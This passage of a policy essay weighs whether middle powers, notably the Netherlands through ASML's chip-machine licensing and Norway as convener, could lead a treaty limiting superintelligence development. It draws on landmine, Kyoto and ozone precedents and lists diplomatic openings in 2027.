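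Dependence on the United States further discourages European governments from championing limits. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the Paris meeting that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year. Even the laboratory that Europe is founding for technological sovereignty has AMD, an American chip company, as a founding partner. A government that antagonised Washington could lose access to chips and models that its companies use, and most European governments also rely on American forces for their defence.

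Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke at Davos in January about the pressure that great powers put on weaker states. Toda Peace Institute's *What can middle powers do when the rules based order is disrupted* (2026) summarises his warning that they use trade and supply chains as leverage. Carney said middle powers will be "part of the menu" unless they bargain together. Joint bargaining would suit AI, because Washington can punish one country more easily than thirty. A government that champions limits alone therefore takes a much larger risk than a core group that announces itself all at once.

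Weakness in AI could lead a government to champion limits. A country that never expects to own a frontier model loses little if development stops, and one that is behind gains time to catch up. Either would have a selfish reason to lead, which is often more dependable than a moral one. But American and Chinese officials would notice that motive and could dismiss the proposal as an attempt by slower countries to hold them back.

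### A treaty without the United States and China

If thirty middle powers accepted these drawbacks and signed a treaty banning the development of superintelligence, it would bind Mistral, and Google DeepMind's London staff if Britain joined. Most other frontier developers are American or Chinese and could carry on, perhaps with researchers who had left the member countries. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, had this sort of difficulty in mind when he said superpower rivalry made a halt impossible.

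Under the landmine treaty, a country that clears its minefields makes its own farmers safer whatever Russia does, but a country that bans superintelligence at home gets almost no protection from one built elsewhere. The Kyoto Protocol is a closer parallel. The United States never ratified it, China had no binding target under it, and Canada withdrew a decade after ratifying. Busby wrote in *Moral Movements and Foreign Policy* (2010) that greenhouse gas emissions were still rising "nearly unabated". An AI treaty among middle powers would therefore be worth having mainly for its effect on countries and companies outside it.

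Countries that agreed to limit frontier AI could refuse to let a developer sell to them unless it kept to the limit everywhere. The 1987 ozone treaty worked partly by similar means, restricting members' trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined. Macron has suggested tying market access to the Paris principles, and the European Union is a large enough market for companies to care. But a limit on development would be harder to enforce than a limit on products, because inspectors would have to look inside laboratories rather than test goods at the border. A company that believed it was close to superintelligence might also decide that reaching it was worth losing its European sales. The participating countries would meanwhile be denying themselves the best models, and could expect American retaliation.

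The strength of this threat depends on the members' share of the world market, so large developing countries would have to join, and they will want something in return. Garekar reports that Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that any durable arrangement must give every state a meaningful stake, not only those with the most advanced models. Poorer countries would be more likely to join a treaty that offered them testing expertise and computing power than one that only imposed prohibitions.

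Stigma is a weaker tool, at least against governments. The nuclear ban has not changed the policy of any nuclear-armed state. Companies may be more sensitive to stigma because they have to recruit scarce researchers who can easily work elsewhere. More than a thousand AI workers have asked for a slowdown, and a treaty would give them a standard to hold their employers to. It would have less effect on a company head who thinks a rival will build the same system anyway.

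Drafting a text that the great powers could join later is cheaper than any of this and needs no enforcement at first. Such a draft could do for AI what Sweden's proposal did for the ban on blinding lasers. If a serious accident persuaded Washington and Beijing to accept a limit, they might have only weeks to agree on one, and a tested draft would save them time. Middle powers might write definitions and inspection rules that neither government could use, but they could reduce this risk by consulting American and Chinese experts throughout.

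A ready text is the best of these replies for the next year or two, because it is useful even if the great powers ignore it at first. But most of the objection still holds. Until the great powers joined, only pressure on markets or supplies would restrain their developers, and a text alone doesn't create that pressure.

### What the Netherlands could gain, lose and use

The Netherlands has unusually strong control over the supply of chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only firm that sells the extreme ultraviolet machines chipmakers need to print the finest circuits. Factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States use them to make the processors that train frontier models. ASML cannot export these machines without a licence from the Dutch government, which has withheld one for China since 2019 at American urging.

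The Netherlands would gain from leading, though mostly in intangible ways. A treaty on AI would suit a country that specialises in international law and already hosts the International Criminal Court and the inspectors who enforce the ban on chemical weapons. It could offer The Hague as the seat of a new institution. Its foreign ministry has also helped to run this kind of negotiation before, as part of the core group on landmines.

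The losses to the Netherlands would be easier to count. ASML earns its money from the expansion that a limit might slow. In 2025 it invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, and the two companies now plan to build computing capacity together in Europe. Prime Minister Rob Jetten signed the Norwegian-Finnish call in September and launched the investment drive with Macron in December. The country also relies on NATO, as its vote against the nuclear ban treaty showed.

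The Dutch government would find it difficult to use ASML's machines as leverage. If it blocked exports, chipmakers could not equip new factories, and the supply of advanced processors would grow more slowly after a year or so. Machines already in use would keep running as long as ASML serviced them, so halting service would have a faster effect. Neither step would affect the processors already in data centres, and both would hurt makers of phones and cars. The United States also has leverage over ASML, because important parts of the machines come from there, including a light source that ASML makes in California. The Dutch have restricted sales to China with American support, but a Dutch government acting alone probably could not restrict sales to the chipmakers that supply America.

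More realistically, the government could attach conditions, for instance by licensing machines only for factories whose AI processors include hardware that lets inspectors verify how buyers use them. It would need partners in Taiwan, South Korea and Germany, where suppliers and customers have as much at stake as ASML, and the United States would still have to tolerate the conditions. But Washington might have its own reason to accept them, because such hardware would help to enforce any later agreement between the United States and China.

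The Netherlands looks like a valuable member of a core group but an unlikely leader of one. Norway seems better suited to lead, because it has no frontier developer to protect and its prime minister has already launched one treaty process, but it has little that an American laboratory needs. The countries with the most leverage over AI tend to have the most to lose from using it, so they have a reason to share the work with others. Norway could convene the talks and absorb the criticism while the Netherlands worked on the supply of chips.

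### Openings in 2027

| Opening | What a willing government could do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's G20 presidency, 2027 | Put a specific limit before leaders, or announce separate talks | The G20 decides by consensus |
| The Bridgetown framework, due by about November 2027 | Ask for thresholds that trigger a halt | It would be voluntary |
| European duties for older models, August 2027 | Press the Commission to restrict a dangerous model | Fear of American retaliation |
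| American-Chinese dialogue, no date | Have a draft ready to offer | The two may prefer to deal alone |

Britain's presidency is the most promising of these because it has a fixed date, and the American and Chinese leaders will have to prepare a position for it. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported on the day of the Paris meeting that Britain wanted to take international AI standards to the G20. The G20 decides by consensus, so it is unlikely to agree on a limit. But a British prime minister could do what Lloyd Axworthy did in Ottawa and end the summit by inviting willing governments to negotiate separately, or let another government invite them.

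The framework that António Guterres requested in Bridgetown gives governments a second occasion, near the end of the year. If they produce it, its testing standards could supply some of the measurements that a prohibition needs. If the talks fail or produce something plainly too weak, a government that wants a limit could cite that as its reason for starting elsewhere. That government would have to prepare during 2027 by choosing one prohibition, finding five or six partners and settling who would pay for the first meeting.
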